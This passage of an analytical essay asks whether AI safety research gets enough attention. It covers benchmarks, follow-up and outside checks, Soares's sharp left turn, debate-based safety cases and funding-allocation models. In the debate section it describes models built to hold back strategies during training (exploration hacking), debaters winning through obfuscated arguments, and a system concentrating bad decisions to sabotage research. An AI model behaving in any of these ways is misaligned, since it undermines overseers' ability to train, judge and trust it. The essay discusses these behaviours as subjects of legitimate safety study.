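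Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, raised several objections. One commenter argued that the correlations reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks, since newer models are more capable and have had more safety training. This could produce a correlation even if a benchmark measured safety perfectly. Another objection was that a developer could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't show cause and effect, but defended them as a practical starting point. He thought the method would work best on models built with similar techniques.

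A more serious difficulty is that a high correlation alone doesn't show whether a problem needs less safety research or more. The post recommends leaving highly correlated properties to capability researchers, because better models will bring them anyway. But according to a footnote, a high correlation might instead mean that the benchmark fails to capture the safety property, in which case the problem may need much more safety research, starting with a better test.

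Later studies have broadly supported the worry about benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. One popular bias score, often the only bias result that companies report, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024, which partly answers the objection about history.

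Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a cruder fault in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, ignores correct "safe" verdicts. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π / (1 + π). In R-Judge *π* is 52.7%, so the program would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

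Benchmarks can also leave out the conditions in which a problem arises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed test isolated, single exchanges with a model. Such tests would be useless for studying safety training that wears off over months.

### Follow-up, failures and outside checks

One paper rarely solves a difficult problem, so continued work is a sign of depth. An analyst can take papers that are at least three years old and check whether any of their authors published on the same problem again. A lack of later papers doesn't prove that they lost interest, because the student who did the work may have graduated or a company may have stopped publishing. A group can also look persistent by splitting one study into four papers.

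Follow-up work is most informative when it could overturn the first result. Wang and colleagues initially compared seven models and saw that those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many research groups would have published after seven models. A second paper that merely applied the apparent trade-off would have looked like continued work on the problem while making the mistake harder to correct.

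Wang and colleagues reported that their first result had disappeared, and the literature on a hard problem should contain such reports. If every paper describes a success, either the researchers have chosen easy questions or they aren't publishing their failures. Counting published failures doesn't show which explanation is right, but finding none is a reason to ask researchers what they tried and abandoned.

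Checks by other teams are better evidence than follow-up by the original team. Desai and colleagues, none of whom had worked on Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing*, studied a related question with their own data rather than repeating the earlier study exactly. They also found that some safety benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability than with each other.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) reports a small pilot study of how common such checks are. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, working alone, coded ten papers for five practices. Four of the papers were on learning from human feedback, three on red-teaming and evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness.

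| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses limitations or remaining risks | 9 | 60–98% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 2–40% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–28% |

Independent verification could be a replication by another team, an outside audit or an external red-team study. Navaie argues that even the upper limit of 28% shows that the practice can't be common. But the pilot counted only verification that the paper itself cites, and other teams usually check a result after it is published, when the paper can no longer cite them. Finding none in the ten papers therefore shows that authors rarely arrange outside checks before publishing, but not how many of the papers were checked later. A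 larger study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way. If it also finds none, the upper limit would fall to about 11%, but the coders would still need to search later papers for checks made after publication.

Navaie's separate audit of eight influential papers has the same limitation. Navaie scored each paper from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met) on each of eight principles, using only the papers and material that their authors had linked. One was the 2017 paper on reward modelling by Christiano and colleagues. Many teams have since reproduced and extended the technique, but that work could not raise the paper's score.

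Navaie's text also describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but the table gives zero only for the two red-teaming papers. The four papers on human feedback averaged 0.75, and the interpretability and robustness papers scored 1 each, which means partly met. All eight scored zero on a principle that covers reporting failures and null results, as well as conflicts of interest and the correction of errors. The audit is therefore a reason to look for missing negative results, but it is too small and indirect to show how often researchers withhold them.

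### A protocol for one problem

Two people could apply these tests to a modest literature in a few weeks:

1. Before reading, write down the problem in a sentence or two, along with some results that would count as progress. This makes it harder to stretch the definition later to fit whatever papers turn up.
2. Collect every paper that cites the main descriptions of the problem, then add the results of a loose keyword search that includes its other names. If there are more than about 200 papers, draw a random sample.
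3. Have both people read each paper separately and record whether it mentions the problem, uses earlier work on it, or tests a claim or remedy. Report how often they agreed before they discussed their differences.
4. For each paper that does more than mention the problem, write down what the authors measured. Check whether a more capable model would have improved the result without any new safety method. A comparison using the same model with and without the method is a good sign.
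5. For papers at least three years old, search forward for later work by the same authors, attempts by other teams to check the result, and reports of failure. Record "none found" rather than "none", since some of this work may be unpublished.
6. Publish the list of papers with the count at each stage, and don't combine the counts into a single score. For the invented problem, the record might be 100 papers that cite it, 12 that use or test the earlier work, 5 with a measurement that fits the problem, and 1 that another team has checked. A funder could then see that a grant for replication might do more good than a thirteenth paper.

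## Whether research reaches the hardest part of a problem

Researchers can work on a problem for years, follow up their results and have other teams check them, yet study only an easier version of it. For example, debate is a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. Some experimenters created that gap in knowledge artificially by letting the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier work and reports that debate helped the judges in those experiments. When the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judges directly. Text-based tests of depth would probably rate both kinds of experiment as real work on oversight, but the experiments without extra information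 are closer to the case people worry about.

### Soares's charge against the field

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that most alignment research does not address the hardest part of the problem. He expects that at some point an AI system will quickly become competent in many areas far outside its training, which he calls the sharp left turn. The hard part, in his view, is that good behaviour learned earlier won't carry over to the new situations as well as the abilities do. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, yet people invented birth control once they were clever enough.

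Soares illustrates how far away a solution is by imagining an AI whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, so this goal is much easier to define than truthfulness or human welfare. He thinks we have basically no idea how to build a system that would keep even this goal after the turn. In his preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that figuring out how to aim such a system at all looks harder than deciding where to aim it.

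Soares then goes through more than a dozen proposals and asks whether each would solve this problem if it worked as intended. His verdicts fall roughly into four groups:

| Verdict | Examples | His reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the hard part away | Training AI to be truthful; training a second model to report what the first one knows | Truthfulness would have to survive the turn too, and the second model might stop understanding the first |
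| Goes around it | Splitting AI into narrow services; agreements between companies or countries | Somebody else may build a general system first, and an agreement only buys time |
| Would help if it succeeded wildly | Interpretability | The tools would have to work on unfamiliar concepts in a far more capable system |
| Attacks it | John Wentworth's search for concepts that very different minds would share; some work on agent foundations | Understanding a system's concepts is a first step towards aiming it |

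His complaint is about how research effort is divided. He wants more interpretability research and doesn't object to people trying to go around the problem. He doubts that Wentworth's approach will work, but he would start to feel hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches of that kind.

His conclusion depends on four premises:

- AI systems' abilities will at some point grow fast and broadly, with much of the growth coming from something other than training, as people's knowledge comes from culture more than from genes.
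- Safe behaviour will not keep up by default.
- Experiments on weaker systems will give little warning of this.
- Most researchers are pursuing goals that, if achieved, would leave the problem unsolved.

The first two are forecasts, and anyone who rejects either has little reason to treat the turn as the hard part. The third matters most for research strategy, because if it is false, researchers could wait for the problem to appear in a mild form and study it then. The fourth is the only one about the field itself, and the only one that a survey of research could check. Soares supports it with his overall impression "weighted by person-hours" rather than a count. He also wrote most of his opponents' lines himself and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their plans.

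Some of the researchers he criticised agreed that their work didn't address a sharp left turn, but thought one was unlikely. Others said he had misread their aims or described the problem too vaguely for anyone to work on it. These replies undermine his claim that the field fails to see the problem, but not his claim that few people work on it. Someone who thought a sharp left turn had a one-in-five chance of happening might still want far more than a handful of people preparing for it.

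### How many people work on superintelligence

Critics have said several times that few researchers work on the hardest part of alignment. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of alignment researchers at about 300 and said that barely any of them worked on the core difficulties. On 12 June 2026, Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) wrote in *PSA* that almost nobody was working on alignment, by which they meant making sure that superintelligent AIs share human values or follow human instructions. They later changed the title to say that almost nobody was "directly working on superintelligent alignment", and called the original title "unnecessarily provocative".

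They gave a list of groups instead of a number:

- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing an idea of Paul Christiano's
- probably Sequent, which had been public for one day
- parts of Google DeepMind that work on agent foundations and debate
- scattered people at universities or working alone

The last entry was two question marks. Nguyen and peterbarnett described much of the field's other work as indirect, including capability evaluations, control, policy and demonstrations. They didn't call this a mistake, and neither works on alignment.

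One commenter replying to *PSA* estimated that "a few hundred" people do direct alignment work, counting research on supervision, interpretability, red-teaming and how training generalises. If that means 300, it is about half the 2025 headcount at technical safety organisations, though that headcount left out most academics. Other commenters named groups missing from the list, such as MIRI, AE Studio, teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and CORAL, a lab that studies the theory of rational agents. Some of them were recommending their own organisations.

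The gap between "almost nobody" and a few hundred comes mostly from the definition used. One commenter asked whether the post meant methods that would work at any level of ability, or methods good enough for the first superintelligent systems, which might then help to align their successors. Debate may belong only in the second group, since another passage in the replies calls it "clearly not indefinitely scalable". The list was also soon out of date, because Coefficient Giving announced its grant to Resolution a month later.

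### The case for studying present systems

The reply that gave the estimate of a few hundred people also defended the incremental work most of them do. Its author thinks foundational research gets too little attention and incremental methods could fail as AI improves very fast. But they also think better scientific understanding and better ways of measuring misalignment could be most of what is needed. On this view, a researcher who builds a deceptive model to study it may do more to prepare for superintelligence than one who reasons about superintelligence directly.

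In research on AI debate, an experiment on an easier version of the problem revealed one of its hardest parts. Theorists first showed that debate could settle very hard questions if the debaters had unlimited computing power. Researchers at OpenAI then had people debate, and some of them won dishonestly by using ambiguous words or arguments whose flaws nobody could find. The second tactic is now called the obfuscated arguments problem, and theorists have been trying to solve it since.

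Commenters on *PSA* also argued that technology has often come before the theory that explains it. Canning came about 50 years before germ theory, and steam engines about 100 years before thermodynamics. Others replied that Einstein developed general relativity mostly from theory. The more serious objection is that inventors could fail and try again. A commenter recalled an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory that killed five people, whereas a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

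Many researchers hope to avoid that by aligning systems only slightly more capable than people and having them do the harder research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that training would leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that those mistakes might not resemble human ones. AI systems built from the same model might also make the same error, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

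Experts disagree about which part is hardest. Soares picks the sharp left turn, while others pick the reliability of human judges or getting a system to learn what its supervisors want in the first place. A paper that misses one expert's hard part may address another's, which is a good reason to spread research over several of them. It is a weaker reason to defend how research is distributed now, because nobody can easily see which problem matters most, and so researchers choose ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, according to the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

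### Evidence that would favour each side

Soares's view would gain support if a safety property lasted through several generations of models and then vanished when a new one suddenly gained broad abilities, especially through what it learned after training. His critics would gain support if they used present models to correctly predict how well a safety method would work on the next generation, even across a large jump in ability.

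*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues in which weaker systems oversaw stronger ones in four games, including debate and finding backdoors in code. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Soares could cite this decline as support. His critics could answer that researchers could measure the decline and fit curves to it, so it doesn't look like a sudden break.

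A smooth curve would do little to change his mind, though, because his third premise is that there will be few warning signs. That makes his view hard to test before it matters. But even people who reject his forecast can ask, as he does, what would remain unsolved if this research fully succeeded.

### Writing down what a solution must establish

AISI's alignment team has turned a similar question into a method. It takes a proposal for aligning AI and sketches the safety case that a developer could make if the research succeeded. The missing pieces then show up as gaps. To measure coverage, an analyst could:

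1. State the proposal, the setting and the main claim, such as "this system will not sabotage our research".
2. Break the claim into smaller ones that together imply it, until a proof, an experiment or some other evidence could support each.
3. Note beside each claim anything that would defeat the evidence for it.
4. Search for research on each claim and mark it as supported, partly supported or blank, with the date.

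Blanks matter because an argument fails if any claim it needs is false. Suppose an argument needs four independent claims, three of which are each 90% likely to be true and one 10%. The argument then has a 7.3% chance of holding. Raising one of the strong claims to 99% increases that to only 8.0%, whereas raising the weak one to 20% doubles it to 14.6%. A field could therefore publish hundreds of papers on the strong claims and barely increase the argument's chance of holding.

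Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, applied the first three steps to debate. One of them, Resolution's Geoffrey Irving, helped to invent debate in 2018. They imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, produces something like a research paper, and is then reset. To call it safe, the company would have to show four things:

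- Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- A system that plays the game that well gives wrong answers only rarely.
- Its error rate stays low after release, because training continues.
- Errors at that rate can't cause a disaster in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The table lists four of the items that the first two claims depend on, along with later research.

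| What has to be true | What researchers had done by late 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer can't win through a flaw that is too hard to find | Proved it for one form of debate, under certain assumptions | More realistic assumptions, and tests of how often such flaws arise |
| The system learns the best strategies and doesn't hold back | Built models that hold back, and begun a theory of learning through debate | A way to show that a system isn't holding back |
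| Judges have no large systematic errors | Tested human and AI judges | Low error rates on questions that nobody can check |
| Slightly wrong probabilities don't change the answer | Defined the condition and posed open problems about it | Evidence that real research questions meet it |

### Flaws too hard to find

A debater can save the judge time by breaking a large question into smaller claims, of which the judge checks only one or a few. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 claims is false, but neither debater can tell which. Checking 100 at random would find the false claim only 10% of the time, so the dishonest debater would usually go undetected.

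*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules. One system, the prover, still breaks the question into small claims, but its opponent, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. In a simplified case, an estimator that suspects one flaw somewhere in 1,000 claims could give each a probability of 99.9%. If the claims are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, its probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the prover no longer wins easily. The prover also can't show where the estimator went wrong, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

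This was progress on a part of the problem that experts had identified as hard. But UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the agenda for its Alignment Project fund, calls every existing form of debate "insufficient in at least some way". The proof that a suitable estimator exists uses an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and the new rules drop the counterarguments that made the original idea attractive. Elsewhere in the agenda, AISI asks for a set of debate questions to test the obfuscated arguments problem. Without one, nobody knows how often AI debaters would use obfuscated arguments.

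### Whether training works

Even a perfect game is useless if the system doesn't learn to play it. A system might avoid trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues describe the lack of any guarantee against this as "a major gap". In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since built models that resist training in this way. Researchers can test remedies on these models, but the work doesn't show how to rule the behaviour out.

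The theory of learning through debate is even newer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier theorists mostly analysed debaters who already knew how the judge decides. It instead analyses debaters who must learn this from one verdict at a time. In some cases, two opponents never learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Such cases may be rare in practice, but they are awkward for a method that relies on opposition to keep debaters honest.

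Experiments have been more encouraging. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues gave the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Another team improved models' mathematics by training them with a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Neither result shows whether a system is holding back its best arguments.

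### Whether the judges are good enough

In experiments with 507 people, Carro and colleagues tested human judges on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

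| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing from one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People in groups with weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly helped people, but single judges were still wrong in 42% of cases, when guessing would have been wrong in 50%. A safety case would need far fewer errors. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their test gave a p-value of 1.0, so this rise could easily be due to chance.

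The results for AI judges matter because Buhl and colleagues expect that a model imitating human judges will decide most debates. Carro and colleagues found that debate gave weaker AI judges no comparable benefit in most settings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a more favourable result, but it tests the narrower question of whether a weaker judge produces better rewards for training a stronger model when it sees a debate than when it sees one-sided advice or the answer alone.

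Lechner and colleagues proved that in some debate problems, *k* wrong verdicts from the judge cause at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes, where *d* is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. If *d* is 10, 20 wrong verdicts cause around 200 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. In ordinary online learning, where a system learns from one example at a time, *k* wrong labels need not cause many more than *k* extra mistakes. The proof allows the wrong verdicts to fall where they do the most harm. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so the result applies mainly to the systematic errors they worry about, such as those from judges who share a bias.

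### Stability, and the limits of the setting

The proof for prover-estimator debate also requires stability, which means that small errors in the intermediate probabilities don't change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues were unsure how to support this assumption and left the box for evidence blank. A question that violates the assumption gets no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. Such failures could be common, since AISI expects most real chains of reasoning to have at least one unstable step. Four of the ten open problems AISI lists for improving debate mention stability.

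The last two claims in the safety case depend on keeping the stakes low. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes five bad decisions. If errors are independent, the chance of five or more bad decisions in one run is about 0.4%. But the system would make about 100 bad decisions over 100 runs, and if it could choose when to make them, it could put five in one run without raising its average. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre and keep training the system partly to prevent this.

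They admit that the low-stakes assumption "probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems". They also assume that the system is not extremely superhuman. These two assumptions exclude most of what Soares considers hardest, so he could accept every item in the table as solved and still say that the field had missed the hard part. Writing the argument down shows which assumptions to argue about, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

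Another weakness of the method is that whoever writes the list may leave out a claim, and Buhl and colleagues can only propose that critics search for missing ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also objects that alignment researchers build these arguments to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in older safety-critical industries use them to find hazards throughout a system's life. The number of open problems under a heading is also a poor guide to the heading's importance. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* warns that some areas have more detail mainly because its staff and collaborators have worked on them more.

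Choosing which proposal to analyse still takes judgement. A funder unsure which to believe could draw up lists for several proposals and look for gaps that appear in more than one. For example, any plan that trains a system with rewards needs some assurance that the system isn't holding back. One commenter on AISI's research agenda didn't expect debate to work but was glad that analysing it had produced smaller problems whose solutions would be useful anyway.

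## How much research would be enough

Judging whether a problem gets enough research requires an adequacy standard, a level of effort to compare the actual effort with. A list of the problem's unsolved parts shows where researchers could work, but not how much work the problem should get. One candidate standard is a fixed share of what companies spend on AI. Another is a share that matches the harm the problem could do. Economists look for the point at which more spending would cost more than it saves. People who expect powerful AI soon tend to ask whether researchers will finish in time.

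### A share of spending on AI

The simplest comparison is with the AI industry's budget. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. One billion dollars is about 0.14% of the $740 billion total.

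The two amounts aren't directly comparable. The $1 billion covers one funder's grants, some of which will last several years, and leaves out everything companies spend on their own safety research. The $740 billion pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that will also last for years. Much of that equipment will serve customers rather than researchers, and some of Amazon's money goes to warehouses. The $740 billion also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

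A wider count of safety funding, based on Manifund's estimates for 13 funders, comes to about $1.85 billion for 2026, or 0.25% of the capital spending. Even if companies spent ten times that amount on safety research, the combined total would still be under 3%. Safety is a small expense next to the industry's building plans, but this comparison can't show whether it is too small, because nobody has argued that a data centre creates a need for safety research in proportion to its cost.

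In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that bigger models and more computing power won't solve the main safety problems, so these problems need research of their own. Few people had worked on many of them, so more research might well make progress. They also thought that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

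These are good reasons for spending more, but they don't show why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable, but if the other two thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get only half as much. They also don't promise that a third would be enough. Some of the problems may need leaps of progress, and they say nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time.

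Anthropic reported using 6% of its research compute for safety work, which is less than a fifth of the proposed share, though the gap in money is probably smaller. The proposal also covers a broad range of work, including reducing bias and defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and much of that might not count towards Anthropic's 6%.

A practical advantage of a fixed share is that safety budgets grow whenever AI budgets do. But the difficulty of a safety problem doesn't depend on a company's budget. If the price of chips doubled, a company might have to spend far more on safety to stay at a third, even though the problems would be no harder. The company could also meet the target by spending the whole third on interpretability, so the standard is of little use for judging whether any one problem gets enough research.

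### Effort in proportion to harm

Health researchers have asked for decades whether governments fund research on the diseases that do the most damage. In an influential 1999 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gross, Anderson and Powe tested how well several measures of harm predicted what the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spent on 29 conditions in 1996. The best predictor was disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the healthy years that people lose to disability or early death. DALYs explained 39% of the variation in funding. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the analysis for 2006 and found that DALYs explained 33%.

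The same data can give an attention ratio for each condition:

attention ratio = share of effort / share of burden

A ratio of 1 means a condition's share of the research matches its share of the harm. The ratios below use Gillum and colleagues' figures, with each share calculated as a fraction of the total for all 29 conditions.

| Condition | Share of NIH funding | Share of DALYs | Attention ratio |
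|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1.3% | 0.04% | 35 |
| AIDS | 24.4% | 2.1% | 11 |
| Breast cancer | 6.0% | 2.5% | 2.4 |
| Dementia | 5.4% | 5.0% | 1.1 |
| Depression | 2.8% | 16.6% | 0.17 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.6% | 6.0% | 0.09 |

Tuberculosis looks heavily overfunded when its burden is measured only in North America, where the disease is now rare, partly because earlier research and public health programmes worked. It remains a major killer elsewhere. A high ratio of funding to burden may therefore reflect past success or a burden measure that leaves out many of the people harmed.

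The choice of measure matters just as much. Depression caused about 1,000 of the 1.8 million deaths in the data, so its attention ratio would be about 50 instead of 0.17 if it were based on deaths. Gross and colleagues had already found that their assessment of funding for some diseases changed with the measure, although AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia appeared generously funded on each measure they used to predict funding.

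Researchers can disagree even when they use the same numbers. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) reused Gillum and colleagues' figures for 27 of the conditions and found that DALYs explained less than 2% of the variation in funding, compared with Gillum's 33%. The results probably differ mainly because Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme cases, while Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentages. AIDS, with its huge budget and small burden, then dominates the result. By contrast, *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases* (Sampat and Buterbaugh) reported that NIH funding was strongly related to deaths and hospitalisations.

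A low attention ratio is also weak evidence that a problem needs more research. *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* compared the number of papers on five eye conditions with the harm each condition causes. Refractive disorders, such as short sight, accounted for 45% of the disability-adjusted life years and 23% of the papers, a ratio of about 0.5. Glaucoma's ratio was nearly 6. But glasses correct most short sight, so people who still suffer from it mostly need an optician rather than more research. AI safety also has problems with a known remedy that developers haven't applied.

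A closer match between research and need is poor evidence that funders are responding to need, because the match can improve by chance. Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research* reports that the worldwide gap between health research and disease has narrowed since 1999, but mostly by accident.

Most of the harm from AI hasn't happened yet, so its burden has to be estimated. Even a rough estimate can sometimes show whether a problem gets a proportional share of research. The conference tracker classified three of its 2,328 safety papers (0.13%) under biological risk, which is less than a proportional share if biological misuse makes up more than 0.13% of the expected harm from AI. Adding every paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, some of which test for biological knowledge, raises the figure to 2.5%. Some of the shortfall may be deliberate, because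 researchers have good reason not to publish details that could help somebody build a weapon.

The ratio doesn't work for interpretability or scalable oversight, because these are ways of reducing harm rather than harms themselves. Interpretability might help with deception, misuse and ordinary malfunctions, so an analyst would have to decide how much of the harm from each to count as interpretability's burden.

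### When proportional effort is best

Matching effort to harm sounds fair, but it does the most good only if research pays off in a certain way. Suppose a funder divides a budget *B* among several problems. Problem *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, which is the harm at stake, and receives an amount *xᵢ*. Suppose also that every doubling of effort on a problem brings the same amount of progress, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $50 million to $100 million. Progress then grows with the logarithm of effort, and the funder should choose the amounts that maximise:

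Σ wᵢ log xᵢ, with Σ xᵢ = B

One more dollar for problem *i* adds wᵢ / xᵢ to the total. If this value were higher for one problem than for another, moving a dollar to it would do more good. At the best allocation, it must therefore be the same for every problem. Calling that common value λ gives:

wᵢ / xᵢ = λ, so xᵢ = wᵢ / λ

Since the amounts have to add up to *B*, λ equals *W* / *B*, where *W* is the sum of the weights. The result is:

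xᵢ = B × wᵢ / W

In the best allocation, each problem's share of the money equals its share of the harm, so every attention ratio is 1. With $100 million and three problems that account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the harm, the best amounts are $60 million, $30 million and $10 million.

The 60–30–10 split applies to all funders' combined spending. Suppose other funders already spend $60 million, $12 million and $8 million on the three problems, and a new funder has $20 million. The new funder should give nothing to the biggest problem, $18 million to the second and $2 million to the third, which brings the totals to $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. Splitting the new money 60–30–10 would leave the second problem $12 million below its share.

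Michael Dickens makes a similar argument, which he calls an "extremely basic case", in a review of neglected AI work for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He suggests that AI systems aligned with human wishes might have a 20% chance of turning out badly for animals. Work on preventing this gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, so he concludes that another dollar probably does more good if spent on that work. He assumes that cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to the amount already invested, which is the wᵢ / xᵢ of the derivation. The conclusion also depends on the two kinds of bad outcome mattering about equally and being about equally easy to prevent.

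Other assumptions about how research pays off give different answers. Lichtenberg (2001), in *The Allocation of Publicly Funded Biomedical Research*, assumed that the chance of finding a cure grows as xᵢ^α, with α between 0 and 1. The best amounts are then proportional to:

wᵢ^(1 / (1 − α))

The exponent is always above 1, so the biggest problems should get a larger share of the funding than their share of the harm. If α is one half, a disease with twice as many patients should get four times the funding. Lichtenberg concludes that spending the same amount per patient on every disease would be inefficient.

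Only some kinds of difficulty affect the rule. If every step on a problem takes ten times as much effort, the logarithmic rule doesn't change, because log(xᵢ / 10) is log xᵢ minus a constant. But if each doubling of effort brings only a third as much progress on one problem as on the others, that problem's weight should fall by two-thirds. Lichtenberg included a similar term for scientific opportunity in his model but had no way to measure it.

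Some problems also need a minimum amount of funding before any progress is possible, perhaps because a team needs a certain number of people, or enough compute to train a large model. The table shows what each assumption implies for the same $100 million.

| Assumption | Problem A, 60% of the harm | Problem B, 30% | Problem C, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling brings equal progress | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million |
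| Progress grows with the square root of effort | $78 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| A doubling brings a third as much progress on A | $33 million | $50 million | $17 million |
| C needs at least $20 million, and the funder pays it | $53 million | $27 million | $20 million |
| C needs at least $20 million, and the funder drops it | $67 million | $33 million | Nothing |

If spending less than $20 million on C would achieve nothing, giving C its proportional $10 million would be the worst choice. Unequal attention ratios can therefore reflect either neglect or sensible planning. To tell which, a funder needs to know how quickly returns to research diminish, and nobody has good estimates of this for safety problems.

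### An economist's answer

An economic calculation could estimate how much the whole field should spend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that American government agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

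In his model, people give up some consumption for a period of years to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end of it. If they spend an amount *x*, the remaining risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α is how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Spending is optimal when the last dollar reduces people's enjoyment now by as much as it increases their expected future enjoyment.

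| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of the removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

With the baseline inputs, the best level is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then varied the inputs one at a time:

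| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation the size of today's | 29.5% |

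He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges. The best amount of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low, the spending was ineffective, or both. If the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, for instance, the best amount would be zero.

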